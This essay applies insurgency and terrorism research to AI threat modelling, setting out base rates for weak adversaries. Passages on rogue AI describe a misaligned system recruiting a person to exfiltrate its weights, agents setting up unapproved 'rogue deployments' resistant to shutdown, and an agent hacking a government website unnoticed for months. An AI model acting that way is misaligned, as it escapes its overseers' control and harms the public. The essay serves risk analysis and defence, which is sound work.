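# What a resource-limited adversary can achieve against a capable state: evidence from insurgency and terrorism, applied to AI

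## The question, the actors and the terms

An asymmetric conflict is a fight between opponents of very unequal strength, such as a colonial army and a guerrilla movement, or a national police force and a few dozen bombers. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft examined about 200 asymmetric wars since 1800. The stronger side won more than twice as often as the weaker side but still lost nearly 30 per cent of the time, a rate that ought to be close to zero if troops and weapons decided wars.

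The exceptions interest governments and, lately, people who study dangerous AI. A criminal with a capable AI system, or an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, would start with far fewer resources than the state it opposed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency at the research organisation RAND, in which participants playing senior US officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Whether the comparison with insurgency holds depends on how insurgents and terrorists have made gains, and on how much of that would apply to AI.

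### Insurgents, terrorists, saboteurs and plotters

An insurgency is a sustained armed campaign by a non-state group to control or replace a government. Metz (2024), in *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, prefers to think of it as a strategy that weak organisations choose because they would lose a direct fight. They prolong the conflict and try to move it into politics and psychology, where they have a better chance. Metz notes that most insurgencies never take root, grow strong or achieve their objectives.

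Terrorism is violence that a group commits against civilians to influence a wider audience. Insurgents often use it, and so do groups far too small to fight an insurgency. Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment, buildings or systems, and the saboteur may be a foreign agent, an insurgent or a resentful employee. A coup is an attempt by people inside the state, usually military officers, to seize the government quickly and illegally. There can be very few plotters, but they are stronger than their number suggests because they use the state's own soldiers and chain of command.

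A resource-limited adversary is a hostile group or agent with far less money, manpower, weaponry or computing power than the state it opposes. Whether an adversary is limited depends on its opponent. In Arreguin-Toft's example, Italy in 1935 was weak compared with the Soviet Union but strong compared with Ethiopia. Arreguin-Toft measures strength by multiplying a side's armed forces by its population, then halves the stronger side's score because great powers have commitments elsewhere. A war counts as asymmetric if the ratio is still at least 5 to 1. Arreguin-Toft admits that the measure is crude, and it can't be applied to a terrorist cell or an AI system, since neither has a population. It also comes from a study of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, a scale that most terrorist groups never approach.

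A capable state is one with working police, intelligence services, armed forces and repair crews across its own territory. The definition includes repair crews because an attack on a power line matters much less if power is restored the same day. The state's reach across its own territory matters because many well-known insurgent victories happened in colonies, or in countries where the government controlled little beyond the area around the capital. Those victories are poor guides to what would happen in a country that the government controls throughout.

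### Five levels of achievement

Scholars who ask whether terrorism "works" often disagree because they measure different things. Krause, in *When Terrorism Works*, separates tactical success (violence and fear), organisational success (a group that survives and grows) and strategic success (political ends), and notes that a gain in one can come at the expense of another. His earlier article, *The Political Effectiveness of Non-State Violence* (2013), similarly distinguishes aims such as overthrowing a regime from aims that benefit only the group, such as more members or funding. Replying to that article on the forum H-Diplo/ISSF, the political scientist Max Abrahms accused Krause of mischaracterising the research, which in Abrahms's reading finds that terrorists almost never attain their political demands. Both can be right, because a group's attacks may bring in recruits for twenty years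 without winning any political concession.

For comparing adversaries as different as a guerrilla army and a piece of software, a finer scale helps.

| Level | What the adversary has managed | How one would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving | It still exists and can still act, despite the state's efforts to destroy it | Years of activity |
| Causing harm | It has killed or injured people, or destroyed property | Casualties, cost of damage |
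| Disrupting services | It has interrupted power, water, transport, health care or communications | People affected, time until repair |
| Extracting concessions | The government has given up something it would otherwise have kept | Demands met, in full or in part |
| Displacing the government | The government has lost power over some or all of its territory | Who governs afterwards |

The table runs roughly in order of what the state loses, but an adversary can achieve a larger outcome without achieving the smaller ones, as the Algerian war of 1954–62 shows. The National Liberation Front (FLN), which fought for independence from France, had an underground network that carried out a bombing campaign in the city of Algiers. General Jacques Massu's troops destroyed the network in 1957. The political scientist Andrew Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, treats this as an unambiguous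 military victory, after which the FLN never regained the initiative. Yet by 1962 President de Gaulle had granted all the rebels' original demands and some they had not thought of when the fighting began, partly because Massu's methods, which included widespread torture, had helped to turn people in France against the war.

Meanwhile the OAS, a terrorist organisation of diehard settlers and their military allies, was killing people to keep Algeria French. It caused a great deal of harm but won no concessions from the French state, and the French army's last task in the war was to hunt it down.

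### Mack's asymmetry of interest

Mack explained how a side can lose on the ground and still get everything it asked for, and his explanation has shaped most later work on the subject. He began with the colonial wars and Vietnam, where the insurgents could not invade France or the United States and so could not defeat either country militarily. Even if they destroyed an army in the field, nothing material stopped the distant power from sending another. The insurgents could win only if that power lost the political ability to go on.

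Mack argues that the distant power tended to lose that ability because the war mattered less to it. The war was "total" for people living under occupation but only "limited" for the distant power, and a limited war does not automatically take priority over a government's other aims. It competes with welfare programmes, tax cuts and other people's careers. As casualties and expenses rise with no victory in sight, the groups that bear the burden begin to ask why they should, conscripts see less reason to risk their lives, and the public judges brutal methods more harshly than it would in a fight for survival. The quarrel at home then adds to the burden of the war. The insurgents must avoid destruction and keep imposing casualties and expenses.

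The war in Indochina fits this well. France had held the territory for over sixty years with a local army of about 15,000 men. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 there and was losing. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu involved only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina, yet it ended the government's will to continue. The Tet offensive of 1968 had a similar effect on the United States, although the communist side was heavily defeated by body count. President Johnson decided not to stand again, and Washington refused a military request for more men for the first time, when it was asked for about 200,000.

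By the same reasoning, rebels should have a much harder time against an opponent that has nowhere to withdraw to. Mack's example is settlers who break with the mother country and govern themselves. They are fighting for their own survival, so the restraints on their use of force almost disappear. For such a government, Mack writes, the question is "not whether to fight the insurgents but how". A capable state that believes an adversary threatens its existence at home is in the same position, so its enemies cannot rely on the political exhaustion that saved the FLN.

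Two of the three settler regimes that Mack named in 1975, Rhodesia and South Africa, later gave way to majority rule. Metz counts both among the "deeply flawed power structures" against which guerrilla and terrorist methods alone have worked. Each excluded most of its own population from power, so neither is much evidence about a government with broad support. In Mack's argument, distance matters only because it usually lowers the stakes. The Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, though both were foreign soil, because it cared a great deal about keeping them. Conversely, a government facing a small campaign at home over a narrow demand might concede because the issue is not worth the trouble, but that would fall far short of displacing it.

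The theory itself also has weaknesses. Interest is hard to measure, as Mack concedes, and it is always tempting to infer from a state's withdrawal that it cannot have cared very much. Mack thought the number of comparable wars too small for statistical tests. Arreguin-Toft objects that the theory explains why strong states sometimes lose but not why they have lost more often over time. The biggest limitation for judging new adversaries may be that, as Mack states openly, the article takes it as given that the insurgents did not lose and examines only how they went on to win. It therefore explains how survival can lead to concessions, but not how many groups survive long enough for the explanation to apply.

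### Misused AI and rogue AI

An AI system could help a human adversary or be the adversary itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), calls the first case misuse and the second misalignment. In misuse, a user directs the system to hostile ends, for instance a hacker who wants help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" loosely enough to include even an instinctive bias picked up in training. A misaligned system that acts outside its operators' control is a rogue AI.

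Most of the older evidence still applies when people misuse AI, because a human group still has to hide, recruit and decide what it wants. The comparison is weaker for rogue AI, since a program has no body to arrest and no obvious cause to negotiate over. Real cases may mix the two. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. People could also set a system loose on purpose, a possibility that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes under loss of control.

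"Loss of control" is the usual term for the danger from rogue AI, but it is too broad to use without defining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, reserves it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system with the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Others treat loss of control as a matter of degree. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports a scale from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that runs from "deviation", which causes harm short of national consequences, through "bounded" loss of control, which is severe and difficult but not impossible to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose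 control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. For example, a rogue AI could wreck a government's ability to govern without taking over the government's role.

Small versions of the rogue case have already happened. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Emily Forlini, September 2026) reported that the company did not know about the breach for months. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, October 2026) described further cases, including two that OpenAI rated "critical" and again found only months later. These are serious failures of oversight, but an agent that breaks into a website is not yet waging a campaign against a state.

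In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation organisation METR examined a capability closer to survival, the bottom level of the table. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own although nobody has approved it or knows about it. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months, so the finding for early 2026 is no reassurance about the end of the year.

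### Bounding and sharpening a threat model

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, with what means, by what steps and against what defences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) places it within the broader practice of risk modelling, which combines laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to an actual harm with estimating how likely and how severe each step is. A threat model differs from other risk models in having an adversary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that some AI risks have no clear adversary, so the method does not suit every danger. It suits misuse directly, and it also suits rogue AI if one is willing to treat the system as an opponent, regardless of what is going on inside it.

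Few such models exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. Developers mostly publish tests of what their systems can do, and Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. For example, a high score on a hacking test is little help in estimating how long an attack would leave a city without water.

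Evidence from past conflicts can improve a threat model by bounding it, which means showing that a step is impossible or improbable, or by sharpening it, which means showing which step matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adversary must acquire the means (probability 0.8), escape detection (0.5), cause damage (0.5) and then keep the damage going faster than repair crews can fix it (0.02), where each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The probability of the whole scenario is then 0.004, or 1 in 250. If history shows that adversaries who reach the final step outpace repairs no more than 2 per cent of the time, that bounds the scenario's probability at 2 per cent, however good the adversary is at the other steps. The example can also sharpen the model by showing where AI assistance would matter most. An AI tool that made acquiring the means certain would raise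 the total only from 0.004 to 0.005, while one that raised the probability of the final step from 0.02 to 0.2 would raise the total tenfold.

A bound of this kind is reliable only if every route to the outcome passes through the step in question. For example, a model that required the FLN to hold its ground in Algiers before it could win concessions would have put the chance of French withdrawal from Algeria far too low. Some developers already check for bounds in their own way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that promises, when a model looks dangerous, to examine "whether there are still barriers to realizing the catastrophic outcome".

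Evidence of what has limited human attackers can also show where AI would help them. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, sustained strategic effects that theorists expected. This is fairly strong evidence that human attackers have a limited ability to turn disruption into political consequences. But Sulmeyer attributes the record partly to attackers' difficulty in predicting what their operations would do and in assembling enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale. Both difficulties reflect a shortage of skilled thought, which AI systems supply. Anyone who applies the same limit to an attacker with AI therefore has to show that it would hold without that shortage.

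## How often the weaker side wins

Anyone building a threat model in which a small adversary defeats a state needs some idea of how often that has happened. The natural starting point is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined set of past cases. Published base rates for the weaker side winning range from about half of recent asymmetric wars to about 4 per cent of terrorist groups. Most of that difference comes from which adversaries the researchers included and what they counted as a win.

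### Two centuries of unequal wars

Arreguin-Toft found that the weaker side won 28.5 per cent of wars between 1800 and 2003. Its share of victories rose steeply over that period, increasing in every half-century.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

The bottom row covers so few wars that if four had ended differently, its figure would move by 9 percentage points. It leaves out the American-led wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which were too recent. The figures also depend on what counts as a win. In the 2001 article that preceded the book, Arreguin-Toft scored stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. That is reasonable for studying why great powers fail to achieve their aims, but a rebel army that fights to a draw may have gained very little.

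Arreguin-Toft explains the weaker side's victories by strategy. A direct approach is meant to destroy the opponent's armed forces, and an indirect one its will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is indirect because it wears an army down while avoiding battle. What Arreguin-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly at the expense of civilians, is also indirect. When both sides take the same kind of approach, the stronger side keeps its advantage and should win fairly quickly. When they take opposite approaches, the war drags on. Because the stronger side expected an easy victory, its leaders then look incompetent and come under pressure to escalate or withdraw.

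The Vietnam War included several of these combinations. North Vietnamese units usually lost when they met American forces in open battle, so the North put more of its resources into the guerrilla war, where American firepower killed many civilians and the war slowly turned against the United States. In the South African War of 1899–1902, the Boers also turned to guerrilla warfare, but Britain responded with concentration camps and won. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps, more than the combatant casualties of both sides combined.

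Overall, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which their approaches differed. Wars of opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years against 2.69. Arreguin-Toft explains the trend by the growth in these wars' share of the total, from 5.9 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2 per cent after 1950.

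The weaker side won more often when the two sides used opposite approaches, but few wars fit that description. The published percentages imply that only about 22 of 170 did, and that the weaker side won about 14 of them. It also won about 35 of the other 148, so most of its victories came in wars that, according to the theory, it should have lost. Arreguin-Toft also warns that many civil and colonial wars left no record of the forces committed or the strategies used. Choosing the right strategy probably improves a weak side's chances, but it can't be the main reason that weak sides win.

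Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, found a similar decline in a separate set of 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. States won roughly four in five before the First World War and two in five after it. They attribute the decline to mechanisation. Soldiers who moved on foot and bought or took their food locally had to deal with the population, and learned to tell insurgents from bystanders. A mechanised army carries its own supplies and has less contact with local people, so it is worse at telling them apart, and it makes new enemies when it punishes the wrong people. In their statistical analysis, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were occupiers and states whose opponents had outside support.

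The effect of mechanisation is hard to isolate because armies mechanised in the same decades that nationalist movements spread and European empires fell apart. States also choose how to fight. Caverley (2010), in *The Myth of Military Myopia*, argues that voters in a democracy may prefer a war of machines and firepower, even where it works badly, because it requires less of them personally. If so, heavy mechanisation is partly a sign that a war matters little to the public, and some of the apparent effect of vehicles would be due to Mack's asymmetry of interest.

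### Insurgencies, mostly since 1945

RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, is more useful for judging how governments fare when they fight at home. It covers 89 insurgencies, almost all of which began after the Second World War. RAND analysts judged that governments had won 28 and insurgents 26. Another 19 had mixed outcomes, in which neither side achieved all it wanted, and 16 were ongoing when the team collected its data in 2006.

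By these counts, insurgents won 29 per cent of all cases, 36 per cent of those that had finished, and 48 per cent of those with a clear winner. Under Arreguin-Toft's rule, which treats draws and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, the figure would be 69 per cent. A rate for insurgent success is therefore of little use without an explanation of how it treats draws.

The median insurgency in Connable and Libicki's data lasted ten years, but it would have been about six if they had kept all the conflicts from the list they started with. They dropped 51 of the 127, mainly because those looked more like coups, civil disturbances or spontaneous uprisings. Nearly half of the dropped conflicts ended within two years, and all but nine within six.

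Governments tended to do better in long wars. Of the insurgencies still active after twenty years, governments eventually won seven and lost three, with the rest mixed or unfinished. Ten decided wars are too few to prove much, and Connable and Libicki call the relationship between time and outcome weak. But the pattern is evidence against the popular idea that insurgents win if they avoid defeat. Mack argued this only about distant powers that could withdraw.

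The kind of government mattered a great deal. Of the 26 governments that lost, 14 were autocracies, 6 were colonial administrations and 6 were "anocracies", states that hold elections without real democracy. Among governments ruling their own countries, anocracies had the worst record, winning only one of their seven wars that produced a clear winner. Connable and Libicki argue that this is because such governments gain little from reform but must hold back from full repression to keep up the appearance of democracy.

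No democracy fighting at home lost, but only about a dozen of these wars had finished. Even if democracies lost one such war in ten, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing no defeats in a dozen.

Insurgents also did badly in urbanised countries. Where less than 40 per cent of the population lived in towns and cities, insurgents won 19 wars and governments won 8. Where the share was higher, insurgents won 7 and governments won 20. Capable police mattered whenever a government defeated an urban insurgency. Insurgents also found it harder to unite city dwellers around a common cause than villagers who shared a grievance about land.

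Income shows a similar pattern. In countries with an income per person above $7,000, governments won seven wars and lost two, while in those below $2,000 they won eight and lost fifteen. However, the team used recent income figures even for old wars, which weakens this evidence. A country that beat its rebels in the 1950s and then grew rich counts as rich, although its wealth may have resulted from the victory.

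The analysts rated each government on whether it could enforce laws and collect taxes throughout the country, which is close to the definition of a capable state. Governments with the highest rating won ten wars and lost nine, which is a reason to doubt that a capable state is safe. Connable and Libicki suspect that some of the odd pattern in these ratings is a statistical accident. Colonial and white-minority governments may also account for part of it, since they could be well organised and still rule people who wanted them gone.

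Popularity separated winners from losers much better. Of the 26 losing governments, 23 had low popularity, meaning that the analysts doubted they could have won a free election against the insurgents. Only one popular government lost. Hindsight may have affected these ratings, because it is easy to judge a government unpopular once it has fallen, but the gap is probably too wide for hindsight to explain all of it. A state that can tax and police its territory but has lost the support of most of its people is apparently much easier to defeat than one would expect from its institutions. State sponsorship, voluntary sanctuary in a neighbouring country and a unified hierarchy were also associated with insurgent success.

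### Terrorist groups and the denominator

Insurgencies on this scale are already large undertakings. The best-known source on smaller adversaries is *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), which covers 648 groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006. Jones and Libicki compiled the list from a database of terrorist incidents, then judged the main reason each group had ended.

According to RAND's summary of the study, 268 of the groups ended, 136 splintered and 244 were still active. A group counts as splintered if it broke up but its members continued terrorism in other groups. Of the 268 that ended, 43 per cent reached a political accommodation with the government, and police and intelligence agencies broke up 40 per cent. Military force ended 7 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent, about 27 groups, achieved victory.

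The 10 per cent is a share of the 268 groups, which are fewer than half of the 648, so it does not mean that one terrorist group in ten wins.

| Groups in the denominator | Number | Share that won |
|---|---|---|
| Ended without splintering | 268 | 10% |
| Ended or splintered | 404 | 7% |
| All groups | 648 | 4% |

The first row leaves out groups that fell apart, which is a common way to fail. The last row counts every active group as a failure, although some may yet win. If the active groups went on to win at the same rate as those that had ended or splintered, the final win rate would be about 7 per cent. It could be somewhat higher, since large groups tend to last longer and win more often. A group drawn at random from this list has roughly a 4 to 7 per cent chance of victory.

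Even that overstates how often terrorism works, because "victory" here means that the group got what it wanted, whether or not it was responsible. Jones and Libicki give the example of the Armenian Resistance Group, which disbanded after the collapse of the Soviet Union brought Armenian independence, though it had played no part in the collapse. They also name three groups that did help cause their own victories: the Irgun in Palestine, EOKA in Cyprus and the FLN in Algeria. All three won before 1968, when the data begin, and were fighting a European power that could leave.

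Win rates also varied greatly with group size. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over 25 per cent of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Of the terrorist groups that took part in an insurgency, 25 per cent won and nearly half ended by negotiating a settlement. Whether a partial settlement shows that terrorism works is disputed.

A group's size is partly a result of its success, because people join movements that already look likely to succeed. A movement of 10,000 also has families, money and local knowledge behind it. The size finding therefore doesn't measure how much labour a group needs. An AI system that let ten people do the paperwork, propaganda and planning of 10,000 would supply only some of what made the large groups dangerous, so the figures are weak evidence that such a cell would win as often as a mass movement.

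### The cases that never enter the data

Selection effects distort all of these rates, because only some conflicts enter the data. The most important effect comes from the minimum death toll a conflict must reach to be counted. Arreguin-Toft included only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Connable and Libicki generally included only insurgencies that had killed at least 1,000 people in total and averaged at least 100 deaths a year. They acknowledge that many movements die out before they reach that size, and that leaving them out may skew the results.

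Counting the insurgencies that collapsed early, before reaching the threshold, would lower the success rate, possibly by a lot. There is no reliable count of these failures, so the size of the correction is unknown. As an invented example, if nine insurgencies collapsed early for every one that reached the threshold, the 26 insurgent victories would come out of 890 attempts instead of 89, and the success rate would fall from 29 per cent to 3 per cent.

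The terrorism data include smaller groups but still miss some. Jones and Libicki note that their source database recorded only international incidents until 1998, so groups that attacked only within their own country before then were less likely to be included. A cell arrested before its first attack would probably never appear. Most of these missing groups presumably failed, so the 4 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low.

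Which rate to use depends on where the threat model starts. The war data badly overstate the chances of a handful of people with a plan, because most failures happen before the data begin. For an adversary that has survived for years and is killing hundreds of people annually, 29 per cent or more is a reasonable first guess, to be adjusted for the kind of state it faces. A threat model that covers both stages requires an estimate of the chance that a group reaches that threshold, multiplied by the chance that it then wins.

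The second big selection effect comes from wars in which the insurgents' opponent could leave. In Connable and Libicki's data, insurgents fighting for independence or majority rule won eight of the nine wars with a clear winner. The exception was the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya, which Britain suppressed a few years before granting Kenya independence. Without these nine wars, the governments' lead grows from 28 wins against 26 to roughly 27 against 18. In wars of secession, where the government would lose part of its own country, governments won about twice as often as rebels.

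Few colonies remain, so a base rate that includes the wars of decolonisation overstates insurgents' chances today, and overstates them even more for a rich country with a broadly accepted government. Such countries hardly appear in the war data. Connable and Libicki's set contains only two wars in rich countries, and the government won both. The Basque separatist group ETA carried out attacks in Spain for decades but killed too few people to be included. Most capable states are absent because no one has managed to start a war of that size against them. Their absence is evidence that displacing such a government is very hard, although it can't be turned into a precise probability.

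### Kabul and Damascus

Two major insurgent victories came after these datasets closed. The Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021, as the United States was completing its withdrawal. In December 2024 a rebel coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus less than two weeks after beginning its offensive, and President Assad fled to Russia.

Afghanistan was also an unintended test of RAND's statistics. Connable and Libicki built a score from features such as a government's popularity, its strength and the insurgents' sanctuary. Among finished wars with a high score, the government had won more than 75 per cent and never lost outright. When they applied the score to the 16 unfinished insurgencies, including the Taliban's, it pointed to 14 government victories, 2 mixed outcomes and no insurgent victories. The Sri Lankan government did defeat the Tamil Tigers in 2009, but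 the Afghan government fell. Connable and Libicki had excluded outside intervention on the government's side from the calculation because it occurred in too few of the wars, but it turned out to be decisive in Afghanistan.

The Afghan government was never a capable state in the sense relevant here. Its rolls listed about 300,000 soldiers and police, but many did not exist, and foreign donors paid for most public spending. The Taliban had long controlled much of the countryside and had a refuge in Pakistan. When the United States withdrew its aircraft, contractors and money, Afghan units surrendered or went home, often without fighting.

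Assad's Syria had a stronger police state, but after thirteen years of civil war it did not control all of its territory. Kurdish-led forces held the north-east, and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham ran its own administration in the north-west, close to the Turkish border. Assad had survived earlier offensives with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. By late 2024 Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. The Syrian army, poorly paid and demoralised, largely stopped fighting.

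The speed of both collapses fits an older pattern. Connable and Libicki found that violence usually declines slowly when a government wins, but that the end tends to come quickly when insurgents win. Soldiers and officials who think the government is finished have a strong reason to change sides before others do. A state can therefore look stable until shortly before it falls, and counting its troops gives little warning.

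Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's victory in Syria also contradicted a forecast about religious groups. No religious terrorist group that ended between 1968 and 2006 had won, and Jones and Libicki concluded that al-Qaida's chance of overthrowing any government was close to zero. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham grew out of al-Qaida's Syrian branch, though it had broken with the parent organisation years before it took power. By then it was also governing millions of people and commanding a sizeable army, unlike the small cells that make up most of the terrorism data. The forecast went wrong because Jones and Libicki treated a group's ideology as fixed and gave too little weight to how weak a particular government might become.

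## Surviving against the state

An armed group is in most danger when it is new. It has few members, little money and nowhere safe to go, and one arrest can expose everyone in it. A group that lasts may acquire spare leaders, hidden supplies and sympathisers who keep quiet. Several researchers have estimated how many groups survive this early period, but their answers depend heavily on which groups they include.

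### The first year

For many years the standard estimate was that 90 per cent of terrorist groups last less than a year. The political scientist David Rapoport suggested it in a 1992 encyclopedia article, before anyone had compiled a worldwide list of groups. He wrote "perhaps as many as 90 percent", but dozens of later authors repeated the number and some exaggerated it. In the 2004 edition of the article he applied it only to left-wing groups, which most people who cited the figure missed.

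Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked the 90 per cent claim against the eight largest global datasets, which cover 1968 to 2013, and none supported it. The share of groups that lasted a year or less ranged from 25 to 74 per cent across the datasets, with an average of 52 per cent.

None of the eight datasets has a share close to that average of 52 per cent. The share is 25 to 28 per cent in three datasets of about 600 groups each, and 59 to 74 per cent in the other five. The three highest figures come from the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks that yields more than 2,000 groups. Phillips thinks the shorter lists probably miss small groups that soon disappeared. But the longer lists may include aliases, cells of larger organisations and drug cartels. A name invented to claim a single attack looks in the data like a short-lived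 group. The true figure probably lies between the two ranges.

Jones and Libicki's list of 648 groups, the source of the 4 per cent win rate above, has the lowest first-year death rate of the eight lists. If the longer lists are right and none of their extra groups won, the win rate falls to just over 1 per cent.

For four of the datasets, Phillips also calculated how many of the groups that survived their first year were gone before their tenth. The four are Jones and Libicki's list, Phillips's own, one by the economists Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler, and one by the criminologist Laura Dugan. Spreading the later group deaths evenly over nine years gives a rough annual rate to compare with the first-year rate.

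| Dataset | Ended within a year | First-year survivors that ended before year ten | Implied annual rate after the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 25% | 62% | 10% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 26% | 35% | 5% |
| Phillips | 28% | 58% | 9% |
| Dugan | 74% | 78% | 15% |

In all four datasets, a group was two to six times as likely to end in its first year as in an average later year, though the datasets differ on almost everything else. The later rates are approximate because groups founded near the end of a dataset have less than ten years of data.

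Left-wing groups were the most likely to end within a year in all four datasets that recorded ideology. In Phillips's own data, 33 per cent of left-wing groups ended within a year, compared with 17 per cent of religious groups and 12 per cent of ethnic groups. The gaps in the other datasets were mostly small. Rapoport's explanation was that ethnic groups have the most stable constituencies.

### Sixteen rebel groups in Uganda

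Datasets of rebel groups usually miss those that fail early. *How Insurgency Begins*, by the political scientist Janet Lewis, tries to include them by tracing all sixteen rebel groups that had formed in Uganda since 1986. The best known is the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted tens of thousands of children and fought in northern Uganda for almost two decades.

Only four of the sixteen became viable. Lewis defines viability in *Initiating Insurgency*, a summary of the research, as keeping a base in the country for at least three months with at least 100 troops. The government destroyed the other twelve or drove them across a border before any of them had held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two.

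Most of these failures are missing from the data used to study civil war. One standard dataset, the Correlates of War, includes only one of the sixteen groups, the Lord's Resistance Army, and dates its war from 1993, although the group formed in 1988. A more detailed dataset includes seven. The invented example in the previous section assumed nine early failures for every insurgency that reached the data, whereas the Correlates of War omits fifteen Ugandan groups and includes one.

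*How Rebellion Begins* (Lewis, 2012) argues that a small new rebel group has a more urgent need to keep information about itself from the government than to persuade enough people to join despite the danger. Scholars usually focus on the problem of persuading people to join, which they describe as one of collective action. Even a weak army can destroy a few dozen poorly armed people once it knows who and where they are. Villagers nearby usually know something, and it may take only a few of them to give the group away.

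According to Lewis, villagers decide whether to talk partly based on what people they trust, mostly relatives, tell them about the rebels. All four viable groups formed in ethnically homogeneous areas, where news passes easily between families. In *Kinship and insurgency*, Merriman (2020) reports on a talk in which Lewis said that news travelled eight times more widely in a homogeneous village than in a mixed one. Merriman objects that Lewis largely ignores what the rebels were fighting for. One of the groups wanted to restore a deposed president, Milton Obote, which must have affected how local people saw it. Sixteen groups and two villages are too few to show how much each explanation contributes.

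By 2020 no rebel group was operating in Uganda. Lewis gives much of the credit to President Museveni, a former rebel, who built an intelligence network with a security representative in every village. The network also helps keep a repressive government in power.

Lewis's argument is mainly about rural areas of weak states. A new group should find the early period even harder in a capable state, which knows much more about what happens in its territory. The risk of detection also deters most people from trying. The few who do try may be unusually competent or reckless, so it is difficult to measure how dangerous the early period is in such a state.

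### What civilians know

Informers remain a danger to groups that survive the early period. In *Small Wars, Big Data*, Berman, Felter and Shapiro argue that what civilians know about insurgents is the key resource in an asymmetric conflict. The state has more than enough force to destroy the insurgents but often can't tell who or where they are. Civilians can, and each chooses whether to inform. They are more likely to inform when the government provides security and services, and less likely when they fear the insurgents' revenge. If enough people inform, the state can dismantle the network. The theory fits Lyall and Wilson's finding that armies did worse when they had little contact with the population.

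A review of the book in War on the Rocks reports that in the Iraqi city of Basra in 2006, each additional tip reduced mortar attacks by 50 per cent and roadside bombs by 15 per cent. These were short-term effects in one city, and they can't be extrapolated far, since at that rate ten tips would, implausibly, have cut mortar attacks by 99.9 per cent. Better security probably also led to more tips, since RAND found that civilians' willingness to report usually reflects the success of the government's security measures.

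Technology such as anonymous text messaging can affect people's choice to inform by reducing the risk of retaliation, as the New York Journal of Books notes in its review of *Small Wars, Big Data*. But information does not guarantee victory. Berman and colleagues conclude in the book that the stronger side may lose the war even though it can almost always win the villages.

### Sponsors and sanctuary

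Insurgents also need supplies and a place to rest, train and plan, and many get both from a foreign state. Among the wars with a clear winner in Connable and Libicki's *How Insurgencies End*, insurgents with a state sponsor won twice as many as they lost. Where the sponsor withdrew its support completely, they won one for every four they lost. Insurgents with no sponsor won 3 and lost 18.

In the Greek civil war, for example, Yugoslavia closed its border to the communist rebels in 1949, and the government defeated them that year. The consistency of foreign support also seems to matter. In Angola, the MPLA had steady foreign support and overtook its rival UNITA, which received help from more than a dozen countries but could rely on none of them.

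RAND describes the effect of losing a sponsor as one of the study's most statistically robust findings. Sponsors may not cause most of the difference, however, because governments like to back groups that already look likely to win and have good reason to abandon those that are losing. The ratios also describe who won, and only among insurgencies that had grown large enough to enter the data, so they are weaker evidence about what a group needs in its first months.

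Insurgents also seem to do better with sanctuary, a place where they can live and organise beyond the state's reach. Those with it won 23 of 52 wars (44 per cent), and those without it won 3 of 22 (14 per cent). Connable and Libicki describe all 74 wars as decided, but only 54 of their 89 insurgencies had a clear winner. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the gap is wide enough that sanctuary probably matters.

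Sanctuary was associated with success only when the host offered it willingly. Insurgents sheltering in a country that did not want them but could not expel them did no better than average. Many of them were stuck in remote jungle or mountains, and about half had little or no outside support. This suggests that much of sanctuary's apparent value comes from the other help a willing host provides.

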